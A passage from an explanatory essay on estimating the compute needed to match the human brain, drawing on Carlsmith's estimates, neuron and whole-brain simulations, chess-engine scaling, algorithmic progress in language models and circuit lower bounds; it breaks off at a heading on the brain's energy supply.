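*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler et al., 2023) describes a much smaller model of the same cell. The model keeps a set of internal values that fade at different speeds, so it doesn't have to reprocess a long window of past inputs at every step. It reproduces the cell's behaviour accurately with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network needed millions. If each number takes part in about one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the model needs about 2e7 FLOP/s per cell.

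The detailed model that both networks imitate is far more expensive than either. Beniaguev and colleagues reported that their network ran about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed model, and Carlsmith used this to make what he calls a very loose estimate of the detailed model's cost. The three descriptions of the same cell compare as follows:

| Description of the cell | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 1e11 cells |
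|---|---|---|
| Detailed biophysical model | 1e10 | 1e24 |
| Seven-layer network | 2e7 | 2e21 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 2e4 | 2e18 |

The simulated cell is the same in every row, so the 500,000-fold drop in compute comes from better descriptions of it. The lowest figure is still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, and none of the rows includes learning. The rows also don't show how well the detailed model matches a living neuron, whose inputs nobody can record in full.

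Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, training a real cortical neuron on a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single cells do a great deal of computing. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Carlsmith points out that the compute needed to predict a system's behaviour can be quite different from the computing the system can do. For example, forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though the hurricane can't perform the supercomputer's computations.

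Some of Carlsmith's experts took a neuron's limited communication as a sign that it does simple work. A neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and send out far fewer. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but notes that turning a small input into a small output can require enormous computation. For example, factoring RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took roughly 900 years of processor time. The argument may still be right, since neurons don't appear to factor large numbers, but nobody has used it to produce an estimate in FLOP/s.

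### Simulating whole brains

Estimates of the compute needed to simulate a whole brain vary for the same reason. According to figures Carlsmith collected, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues estimated in a 2009 study that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 1e18 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated 1e18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and about 4e29 for one that follows the brain's molecules.

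Some of the compute in these projects goes to work that the brain doesn't do. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program used extra computation to recreate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. He estimated that running the simulation at the brain's speed would take about a million processors at 384 GHz, many times the clock speed of an ordinary chip.

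*Simulation and Assimilation of the Digital Human Brain* (Wenlian Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of up to 86 billion simple spiking neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on 14,012 graphics chips. That is about 550 synapses per neuron, fewer than the 1,000 to 10,000 in most estimates for real brains. In simulations of mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues identify the speed of the connections between chips as a bottleneck alongside memory.

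For smaller animals, hardware is less of an obstacle. A single graphics chip can simulate an insect's entire nervous system, and researchers have mapped every neuron and synapse in the brains of several adult fruit flies. Models based on these maps reproduce some known circuit activity, and models of the nematode worm reproduce particular behaviours. But researchers haven't agreed on how to test whether a simulation is faithful, or on which biological details a faithful one needs.

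Knowing the wiring is also less useful for these models than it was for the chip that Jonas and Kording studied. The Visual6502 team could run the chip's games once they knew its wiring, because every transistor follows the same known rule. Neurons don't all follow one rule, and most wiring diagrams of brains leave out the molecular details that determine how strongly each synapse acts and how easily each cell fires. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recordings of normal activity often fit several different settings of a model equally well. They suggest collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies. The next step would be to test which details matter, in effect a search for the brain's equivalent of an instruction list.

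A brain-sized simulation may fail to behave like a brain because its rules or settings are wrong, so its failure is poor evidence that it needed more FLOP/s.

### Do brains hide their physics?

Matching the brain may take more than a tiny fraction of the compute needed to simulate it, even if simulating a V100 takes hundreds of thousands of times more compute than the arithmetic the chip performs. Engineers deliberately made the V100's physics irrelevant to its programs, so that people could write software without thinking about voltages. Brains evolved without that constraint, so any physical effect that improved an animal's behaviour could become part of how its brain works.

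Adrian Thompson showed that this can happen in silicon, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He used an evolution-like search to wire 100 cells of a chip whose circuits software can rewire, keeping the versions that best distinguished a low tone from a high one. The circuit had no clock and didn't have to keep its signals at clean 0s and 1s. The search found a circuit that worked, but some of the cells it needed had no wired path to the output. They seem to have acted through physical side effects that a normal design would suppress. The circuit also worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. A simulation of only the logical wiring would have missed part of how the circuit worked.

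Brains may have a parallel in the weak electric fields that active neurons create, which can affect neighbouring cells without a synapse. In a 2019 experiment that Carlsmith describes, a slow wave of activity crossed from one piece of brain tissue to another after researchers had cut the two apart, and it stopped when they cancelled the electric field. But such fields usually shift a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, and a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire. It is still unclear whether the fields do anything useful in a living brain.

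Even when evolution does exploit physical detail, a program may be able to produce the same result with little compute. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think the detailed physics of its branches and cell body carries out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. Modelling the currents in that cell would take a lot of arithmetic, but a program could do those three operations directly. Similarly, a short, simple program could tell two tones apart, as Thompson's circuit does.

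Brains may also have a natural boundary between the details that matter and those that don't. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others. A model that gets those signals right can ignore everything else in the cell. This boundary is less clean than a chip's, though. A neuron either fires a spike or doesn't, which suggests that a model could leave out much of the physics behind the spike. But in some neurons the height and duration of a spike change how much chemical the neuron releases, and some cells release chemicals continuously without spiking.

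Noise is another reason to doubt that the finest details matter. Some synapses release their chemical in response to fewer than one spike in ten. The neuroscientist Christof Koch doubts that quantities such as a neuron's voltage have more than about 100 distinguishable levels, because random fluctuations blur finer differences. In one of Izhikevich's simulations, changing a single spike among millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Disturbances constantly shift the timing of spikes in real brains, yet people still recognise faces and finish sentences. Anders Sandberg concludes that a brain whose function depended on microscopic details would behave erratically.

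Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the rhythm-making circuit in the crustacean stomach and found that very different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties produced almost the same rhythm. A program could therefore produce the rhythm without copying any one combination exactly.

Neither argument leads to a number. Noise limits how precisely each part of the brain can work, but it doesn't limit how many parts do useful work, and a large group of unreliable cells can carry a precise signal if other cells average their activity. The randomness might even be useful. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith it was an open question whether the brain controls the randomness of its synapses in complex ways. Several experts suggested that noise should set an upper limit on the compute needed to match the brain, but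 Carlsmith didn't know how to calculate one.

The V100's ratio of 300,000 can't be used as the missing number either. It compares arithmetic with the switching of individual transistors, whereas Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s comes from counting spikes and allowing a modest amount of arithmetic for each. That range already leaves out most of the physics, so dividing it by 300,000 would remove much of the same detail twice. The chip results are a stronger reason to distrust figures such as 1e24 or 4e29 as estimates of what a machine needs to match the brain, because those figures come from modelling the physics of cells or molecules.

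## Do machines match parts of the brain with less compute or more?

Besides counting spikes, researchers can estimate the brain's FLOP/s by studying machines that already do some of the same jobs as parts of the brain, such as detecting edges or naming the object in a photograph. They measure how much compute a machine uses for one of these jobs, work out what fraction of the brain does the same job, and scale up. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It doesn't require deciding which biological details matter, but it works only if the machine and the tissue do the same job and the rest of the brain needs about as much compute for its size as the sampled part.

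### The retina

The retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, seems a good place to start because researchers have a fair idea of what it does and can record its output. About a million of its neurons, the ganglion cells, send fibres down the optic nerve to the brain. Hans Moravec assumed each one signals whether there is an edge or some movement in a small patch of the scene. A computer-vision program needed about 100 calculations to detect either, and repeating them ten times a second was enough to keep up with human vision. Multiplying 1e6 cells by 100 calculations and 10 repetitions gives 1e9 calculations per second for the retina. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

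Some neural networks take in images and predict how each ganglion cell in the retina will fire in response. Doing this for all million cells would take 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain in the same way implies 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP/s.

Both estimates are for the same tissue, but they are based on different tasks. Moravec's program uses 1,000 calculations per second per cell. Its output only has to be as useful for seeing as the retina's, so it doesn't have to predict when a particular cell will fire. The networks use 1e7 to 1e8 FLOP/s per cell because they have to match the responses of living cells, including quirks that the rest of the brain may ignore.

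However, Moravec's definition leaves out some things that retinas do. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, a group of electrically connected cells in the mouse retina registered the front edge of a moving object at nearly the same place regardless of the object's speed. A model's accuracy also depends on the inputs used to test it. In 2001 Keat and colleagues used a very simple model to predict ganglion cells' responses to random flicker. The model's spikes matched a real cell's about as closely as the cell's own spikes matched each other across repeated trials. But random flicker is an artificial input, and a model that predicts responses to it may not predict responses to ordinary scenes.

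Moravec's definition is closer to the right one for a machine that only has to do what people do, because no human task requires reproducing the spikes of individual cells. His figure is probably too low if the retina's other functions matter for seeing. The networks' figure is better treated as a loose upper limit, and only to the extent that their predictions are accurate. Carlsmith gives both figures less weight than his estimates from spikes and synapses, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and, for example, lacks some prominent kinds of computation in dendrites.

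### Vision and language in the cortex

The visual cortex is more like the rest of the brain, but its job is less clear. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses 1e10 FLOP per picture, so it needs 1e11 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18% of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If the visual cortex only labelled pictures, matching the whole neocortex would take only about 6e11 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also helps people judge distances, follow movement and guide their hands. If labelling takes up just 1% of its capacity, the estimate rises to 6e13 FLOP/s. Nobody knows the true percentage, so the estimate depends mostly on a guess. Carlsmith treats such estimates as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

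Byrnes made a similar comparison for language. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, can do. If the brain performs 1e14 FLOP/s and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, that tenth uses 3e12 FLOP per thought. Byrnes loosely likened a thought to one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, which he estimated takes 3e11 FLOP, a tenth as much. A commenter on his post raised the GPT-3 figure to about 8e11 FLOP and pointed out that if the brain performs only 1e13 FLOP/s, the tenth of the cortex uses 3e11 FLOP per thought. Those two figures are roughly equal, given their uncertainty. Nobody has tested whether a pass through GPT-3 corresponds to a thought, and GPT-3 was far from matching an adult's use of language.

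The table compares these machines with the same share of Carlsmith's range for the brain. It uses Moravec's ratio for the retina and treats the cortex as the whole brain.

| Job | Machine's FLOP/s | Brain part's share of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, detecting edges and movement | 1e9 | 1e8 to 1e12 |
| Retina, predicting spikes | 1e13 to 1e14 | 1e8 to 1e12 |
| Visual cortex, labelling pictures | 1e11 | 2e12 to 2e16 |
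| Language areas, one GPT-3 pass per thought | 3e12 | 1e12 to 1e16 |

Only the spike-predicting networks need more compute than the tissue's share, and no human task requires the predictions they make. The picture-labelling network needs less, but it does only part of the visual cortex's work. The comparisons are consistent with Carlsmith's range but don't narrow it much.

### Chess on old hardware

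The functional method can also give too high a figure, because the machine in the comparison may use more compute than the task needs. In chess, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that the machine had 480 custom chips that together examined about 200 million positions a second. An ordinary processor would need up to 40,000 instructions to examine each position, so Hsu rated Deep Blue at about 8 trillion operations a second. That is close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the entire brain, so an observer in 1997 could reasonably have concluded that playing chess like Kasparov takes about as much compute as matching a whole brain.

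In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well a modern chess program would have played on older computers. "Hardware overhang" means that the hardware for a task exists before the software that can make good use of it. Hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs, and limited how many positions it could examine. He ran 10,000 games against slower copies of it and older programs, then used published benchmarks to work out which old computers would have run it at each speed. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions a second, about the speed of an Intel 486 desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue's rate was roughly 120,000 times higher.

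Hippke repeated the test a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time counting the positions examined directly instead of converting from processor speeds. Selected results show how the program's rating fell as its compute shrank:

| Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
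| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level when it examines between 68,000 and 137,000 positions a move, while Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion. Another set of tests, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, supports this estimate, because fewer than 100,000 positions a move were enough for Stockfish to beat a program about as strong as the best human players. The ratings behind these comparisons come mostly from games between programs, and Kasparov never played a slowed-down Stockfish, but an error of 100 rating points would change the compute by only a factor of about two.

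In the second test, the year when a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov also moved from 1994 to 1997. Desktop programs reached that level in about 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware improvement. In his first test, Hippke put the better software's advantage over desktop programs of the period at two to three orders of magnitude. The advantage over Deep Blue is larger because Deep Blue relied on enormous speed and used methods that are simple by modern standards.

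Stockfish didn't reach the minimum either. It lost 14 points when its compute was halved at the top of the table and 335 points at the last halving at the bottom. The larger loss could mean that Stockfish was approaching a real limit for chess, and Hippke suspects that improvements on very slow machines are running out. It could also mean only that Stockfish's developers don't tune it for machines that slow.

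In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. The compute needed to play at the same level therefore fell by a factor of about 1.5 each year on average. Finding these improvements also took compute, because Stockfish's developers test changes to the program by having it play thousands of fast games.

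The result shows that the first machine to match people at a task can use 100,000 times more compute than the task needs. It doesn't show that a 486 could have matched Kasparov's brain, which did a great deal besides play chess. Paul Christiano said in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes checked this against neural networks that play chess, which he thinks have fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers. A honey bee has about a billion synapses.

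### How fast do language models improve?

Language models have no equivalent of the 486 test, but several groups have estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. These estimates cover training compute, so their rates don't apply directly to the compute needed to run a model. The two sometimes move in opposite directions. By one estimate, the switch to "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, was equivalent to a tenfold gain in training compute, but these models take much more compute to run.

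Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models released since 2012. They separated the gains due to larger models and more data from those that came with time. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell about threefold each year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

The research group Epoch AI got about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It combined the results of many tests into one capability score for each model, then related that score to training compute with a straight line:

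capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The estimate assumes that better algorithms raise b but do not change k. The line then moves up with the same slope, and a new method saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one.

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls 16- to 60-fold a year. MIRI called this catch-up progress. Its estimate differs from the threefold rate partly because the two groups measured different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while MIRI used benchmark scores, which also reflect the further training developers do after a model has learned to predict text.

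Catch-up rates may also overstate how much algorithms have improved. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Suppose a large model takes 1e25 FLOP to train, and a small model trained on its answers matches it with 1e23 FLOP. This looks like a hundredfold gain, but nobody could have trained the small model that way without first building the large one. Developers can also train a small model on material that resembles popular tests, which raises its scores more than its general ability.

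These two problems affect estimates of running compute differently. A distilled model runs with less compute, so if it has the larger model's abilities, it is good evidence that the smaller amount is enough. A model that has only been prepared for the tests is not good evidence of this.

The compute needed can't keep falling at a constant rate for long, whichever estimate is right. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP to train, and a sixfold fall every year would reduce that to about one FLOP within 30 years.

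### Gains that need large computers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without individual improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. All the changes they tested, including a new network design, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, although multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total at small scale to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

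Their explanation is that the biggest gains grow with the amount of compute. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, the design behind current language models. They trained both kinds at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to about 1.3e22 FLOP, the scale of models from 2023, gives a factor of 352. The other large gain, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at that scale. With smaller improvements, the total gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1-fold a year. The two gains that depend on scale account for 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale.

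At about 1e16 FLOP, by contrast, the total efficiency gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. The annual rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers of one modern type appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the series shows an initial twofold gain and no further improvement, because its models differ only in size.

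Ho and colleagues had tested whether the benefit of better algorithms depends on scale in this way, found little support for it in their data, and judged the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they trained the competing designs themselves instead of inferring the difference from historical models that varied in many ways at once. But their largest model had only 29 million adjustable numbers, and they reached their figure for 2023 by extrapolating a trend across several orders of magnitude. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

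*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the dependence on scale as established and describes an extreme version, in which a better algorithm has no effect until someone has enough training compute to use it. The *Rosetta Stone* analysis allows for a milder version, in which better algorithms make the line steeper by raising k and so help large models more than small ones.

A threefold annual gain at the frontier therefore doesn't mean that a small computer can do three times as much each year. Similarly, Hippke noticed that the advantage of modern chess software shrank on the very oldest machines.

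### Could a gaming PC run a human-level AI?

Byrnes argues that brain-level abilities need little hardware. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he means a system that could invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He assumes that researchers have known how to build AGI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient. In January 2023, he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

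Byrnes starts his compute estimate from Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses. He thinks 1e14 synapses and an average of 0.1 spikes a second are better estimates than 1e15 and 1, so he uses a range of 1e13 to 1e14 spikes arriving at synapses each second. He allows 1 FLOP for each, because one plausible account of what dendrites compute needs little more than simple logical steps. That gives at most 1e14 FLOP/s, and the graphics card can perform 8.3e13 FLOP/s.

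Byrnes thinks the true requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program written by someone who understood the brain's methods would not need to simulate neurons, just as an Atari emulator does not simulate transistors. He admits that he does not justify this number. He later cited emulators of the Super Nintendo games console, where a perfect copy needs about 100 times as much compute as a good-enough one, but the programmers of those emulators knew what the console was supposed to do.

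Byrnes makes a more unusual argument about memory, that all the brain's synapses together store only about 10 gigabytes of distinct information. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and that it contains about 100 times as much knowledge as any person has of vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's share of that kind of knowledge would then fit in about 1 gigabyte. If it takes up a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he notes that someone who permanently remembered 100 bits every second for 25 years would store 10 gigabytes. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

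In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books. He didn't think this changed his conclusion. But 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in the card's own 24 gigabytes of memory, and even if it did, the card could read through it only ten times a second.

The argument looks weakest on memory. One commenter objected that it assumes a language model from 2022 already stores everything human-level language requires, and said the hardest part of the question is how much a human-level system must store. Another pointed out that graphics cards reach their advertised speed only on dense tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense table of them would be mostly zeros, and running a brain model that way would take about 1e17 FLOP/s. The commenter added that the model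 would need about 100 graphics cards just to read its connections from memory fast enough. Byrnes answers that a good program wouldn't have to copy the brain's connections at all. He may be right, but his estimate then depends on a program that nobody has written.

Byrnes lists his doubts in order of likelihood. The most likely, he thinks, is that the brain uses some principle that saves an enormous amount of compute, and that researchers will fail to find it and use larger computers instead. He ranks problems nobody has thought of second. He also allows that his argument about memory may be confused, in which case an AI might need 10 to 100 terabytes, as a count of synapses would suggest. He thinks it less likely that researchers will settle on an algorithm in which only a small part is useful and never notice that the rest is unnecessary.

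When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that a human-level AI would need 3e17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thought this was more than 3,000 times too high. He suspected that the forecasters were assuming no important improvements in algorithms before then.

### Are the remaining tasks the expensive ones?

The functional method works only for tasks that machines can already do. If machines tend to master the tasks that need the least compute first, estimates based on those tasks will be too low for the brain as a whole. Christiano raised this possibility when he discussed chess. He thought that science clearly makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better.

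A few abilities that need far more compute than the rest could greatly raise the total. Scaling up the GPT-3 comparison gives about 3e13 FLOP/s for the whole cortex. If nine-tenths of the cortex can be matched at that rate, but the remaining tenth needs 1,000 times as much compute for its size, the total rises to about 3e15 FLOP/s, almost all of it for the tenth that the comparison left out. Byrnes thought that people's main advantage over the AI systems of 2023 was working out how to do tasks they didn't already know how to do. The compute needed to label pictures and predict text may be a poor guide to how much that ability needs.

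But a task can also be hard for machines because researchers don't know how to specify it or have few examples for the machine to learn from. Similarly, simple models in neuroscience have succeeded mostly in the senses and the control of movement. Carlsmith thinks this may be because researchers can more easily measure the inputs and outputs there, not because those parts of the brain do less computing. Chess and Go once seemed to require the full range of human thought, but chess turned out to need very little compute.

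The first machine to do a new task may be as wasteful as Deep Blue was, so it won't show how much compute the task needs. We learn more over the following years, as people try to do the same task with less. For chess, the requirement fell until a 1990s desktop computer was enough. If original scientific work still needed a lot of compute after a similar effort, that would be much better evidence that some of the brain's abilities take a lot of compute to match.

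## Can the minimum compute for human-level performance be bounded from below?

Failing to do a task with less compute, even after a long effort, does not prove that it is impossible. One working program proves that the compute it uses is enough, but proving a minimum requires ruling out every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. Stockfish can play chess at Kasparov's level by examining fewer than 140,000 positions a move, but no number of test games could prove that 1,000 positions are too few. Carlsmith notes the same asymmetry.

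A proof also needs an exact definition of the task, which exists for multiplication but not for reviewing a paper as well as an average referee. Most proofs cover only programs that give the right answer for every input, while people make mistakes and often settle for something good enough. A delivery driver whose route is 5% longer than the shortest has still done the job, so a proof about finding the shortest route wouldn't apply to the driver.

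### What mathematicians can prove

Computer scientists often state lower bounds on computation in terms of circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) explains that such a circuit is equivalent to a simple program in which each line performs one operation on two values, each either an input or an earlier result. A circuit's size is its number of gates.

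In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that most functions need enormous circuits. With n input bits there are 2^n possible inputs, and a function can give 0 or 1 for each of them, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions. To specify a circuit with s gates, a designer picks one of 16 operations for each gate and two sources for it from the n inputs and s gates. The number of circuits of that size is therefore at most

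(16 × (n + s)²)^s

When s is well below 2^n/n, there are far fewer circuits than functions, so most functions have no circuit that small.

For a typical function of 100 bits, Shannon's 2^n/n is about 1e28 gates. At Carlsmith's highest rate, about 2.5e24 spikes arrive at a brain's synapses in 80 years. Even if each spike did the work of 100 gates, a lifetime would be too short to compute such a function once. The functions people compute are therefore not typical in Shannon's sense, and his argument gives no lower bound on the compute they require.

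A lower bound for a human task would need a proof about that particular function, and mathematicians have made almost no progress on such proofs. *A (17/7 - o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) credits Mishra and Santhanam with the highest proven bound for a function that computers can evaluate quickly. For an input of n bits, it is 4n gates, less a correction that grows only with the logarithm of n, or roughly 400 gates for 100 bits. The record had been 3.1n since 2021, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) still gave it as 3.5n in October 2026.

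These proofs use a method called gate elimination. The mathematician fixes the circuit's inputs one at a time and shows that each step makes several gates unnecessary. If fixing each of the n inputs removes at least three gates, the circuit must have had at least about 3n gates. The number of cases to check grows quickly, and one formal version of the method cannot prove a floor above 5n, according to Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026) in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*. They also say that nobody has proved a floor of even 10n for any specific problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

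One of the best-known problems in NP is 3-SAT, which asks whether any setting of a list of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a given list. Each condition offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Most researchers believe that large cases take an enormous amount of time to solve. But for the bit encoding that Yianni and Allahyar studied, the elementary lower bound was n − 1 gates, and they raised it to about 2.4n.

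*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Shannon's scale. It proves that either some problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time needs at least 2^n/(2n) gates, or an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P differs from NP is true, but it doesn't establish which. Under the P versus NP conjecture, some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved quickly. Michael Sipser, who worked on that conjecture in the 1980s, told Quanta Magazine for *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) that there is "no road map" to a proof.

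### A floor that researchers assumed

Because proven lower bounds are so low, researchers often assume a high lower bound for one problem and use it to derive bounds for others. The usual assumption has been the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 and which hundreds of later results depend on. It holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(εn), for some fixed ε above zero.

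On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the algorithms' running time as 2 raised to a power of order n log log n/√(log n). That power grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI checked its proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but no outside expert had validated it when Enter.co published *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise a review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Williams, who has long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Brunner and colleagues treat the refutation as settled, while *Monotone Local Search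 with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still calls it a claim.

Most of the lower bounds derived from the hypothesis need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues show that many of them hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict. The algorithms have no practical use so far. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), no algorithm in a class that includes all the known constructions saves time on general 3-SAT instances with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

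Still, specialists relied on this lower bound for more than 25 years without a proof. Researchers have done far less work on the minimum compute for human tasks, so the impression that the compute required can't fall much further deserves less trust.

### Tasks with no fastest program, and programs with no arithmetic

Some tasks have no minimum compute. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that, however large a speedup one chooses, there is a task for which any program can be sped up by that much on all but a finite number of inputs. If the chosen speedup is from T steps to about log T, a program that takes 1e30 steps on one of these inputs can be replaced by one that takes about 100. The faster program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end, so the task has no fastest program.

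This is unlikely to matter for human tasks. Blum constructed his examples specially, and the speedups may apply only to inputs larger than anyone will ever encounter. People can also take in only a limited range of inputs. On a limited range, each correct program has a worst-case number of operations. These worst cases are whole numbers, so there is a smallest one. An exactly specified human task therefore has a minimum, but the program that achieves it may be little more than a table of stored answers.

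Multiplying two 8-bit numbers shows how memory can replace arithmetic. A program without a table can do it with up to seven additions, as in long multiplication. A program with a small table of 4-bit products can split each number into two halves, look up the four products of the halves, shift them into place, and add them. A program with a table of all 65,536 possible products can look up the answer without doing any arithmetic.

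| Method | Memory for the table | Look-ups | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | None | 0 | Up to 7 |
| Table of 4-bit products | 256 bytes | 4 | 3 |
| Table of 8-bit products | 131,072 bytes | 1 | 0 |

The memory a lookup table needs grows quickly with the size of the input. A table of the products of every pair of 32-bit numbers would take about 1.5e20 bytes, or 150 million terabytes. A table with a reply to every possible 100-character message in a 30-character alphabet would need about 5e147 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But smaller tables are practical, and chess programs use them to play endgames perfectly.

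A lower bound on the FLOP needed for a task is therefore meaningful only with a stated limit on the machine's memory. Carlsmith excludes giant lookup tables, but says that trade-offs between FLOP/s and other resources may still complicate the question.

Circuits avoid the problem because every gate that helps to select a stored item counts towards their size. Carmosino and colleagues prove that a circuit built from AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least about 2N gates, not counting NOT gates, to pick out one of N stored bits. A computer with ordinary memory does the same job in one look-up. A lower bound on gates therefore can't be converted into a lower bound on FLOP without further assumptions about the machine.

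### How many steps must a transformer write?

Researchers can prove more when they consider only one kind of program. A transformer passes each word-fragment through a fixed number of layers, so it may have to write out intermediate steps to finish a long calculation. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang, Rofin and colleagues (2025) studied how many steps various problems require. They proved that for parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the length of the string.

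*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) gives the exact number of steps a single-layer transformer must write to solve some problems. If a question requires ten look-ups in a row, and each result determines what to look up next, the transformer has to write ten steps. Finding the position of the fiftieth 1 in a string takes fifty steps.

Both proofs use an idealised transformer in which each attention unit, the part that fetches information from earlier text, can draw on only one position at a time, whereas real models blend information from many. We can also infer little from these lower bounds about the compute other programs need. A transformer with 10 billion weights uses about 2e10 FLOP for each step it writes, so at one step per bit it would need 2e13 FLOP to compute the parity of 1,000 bits, which a circuit can do with 999 gates.

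### The brain's energy supply

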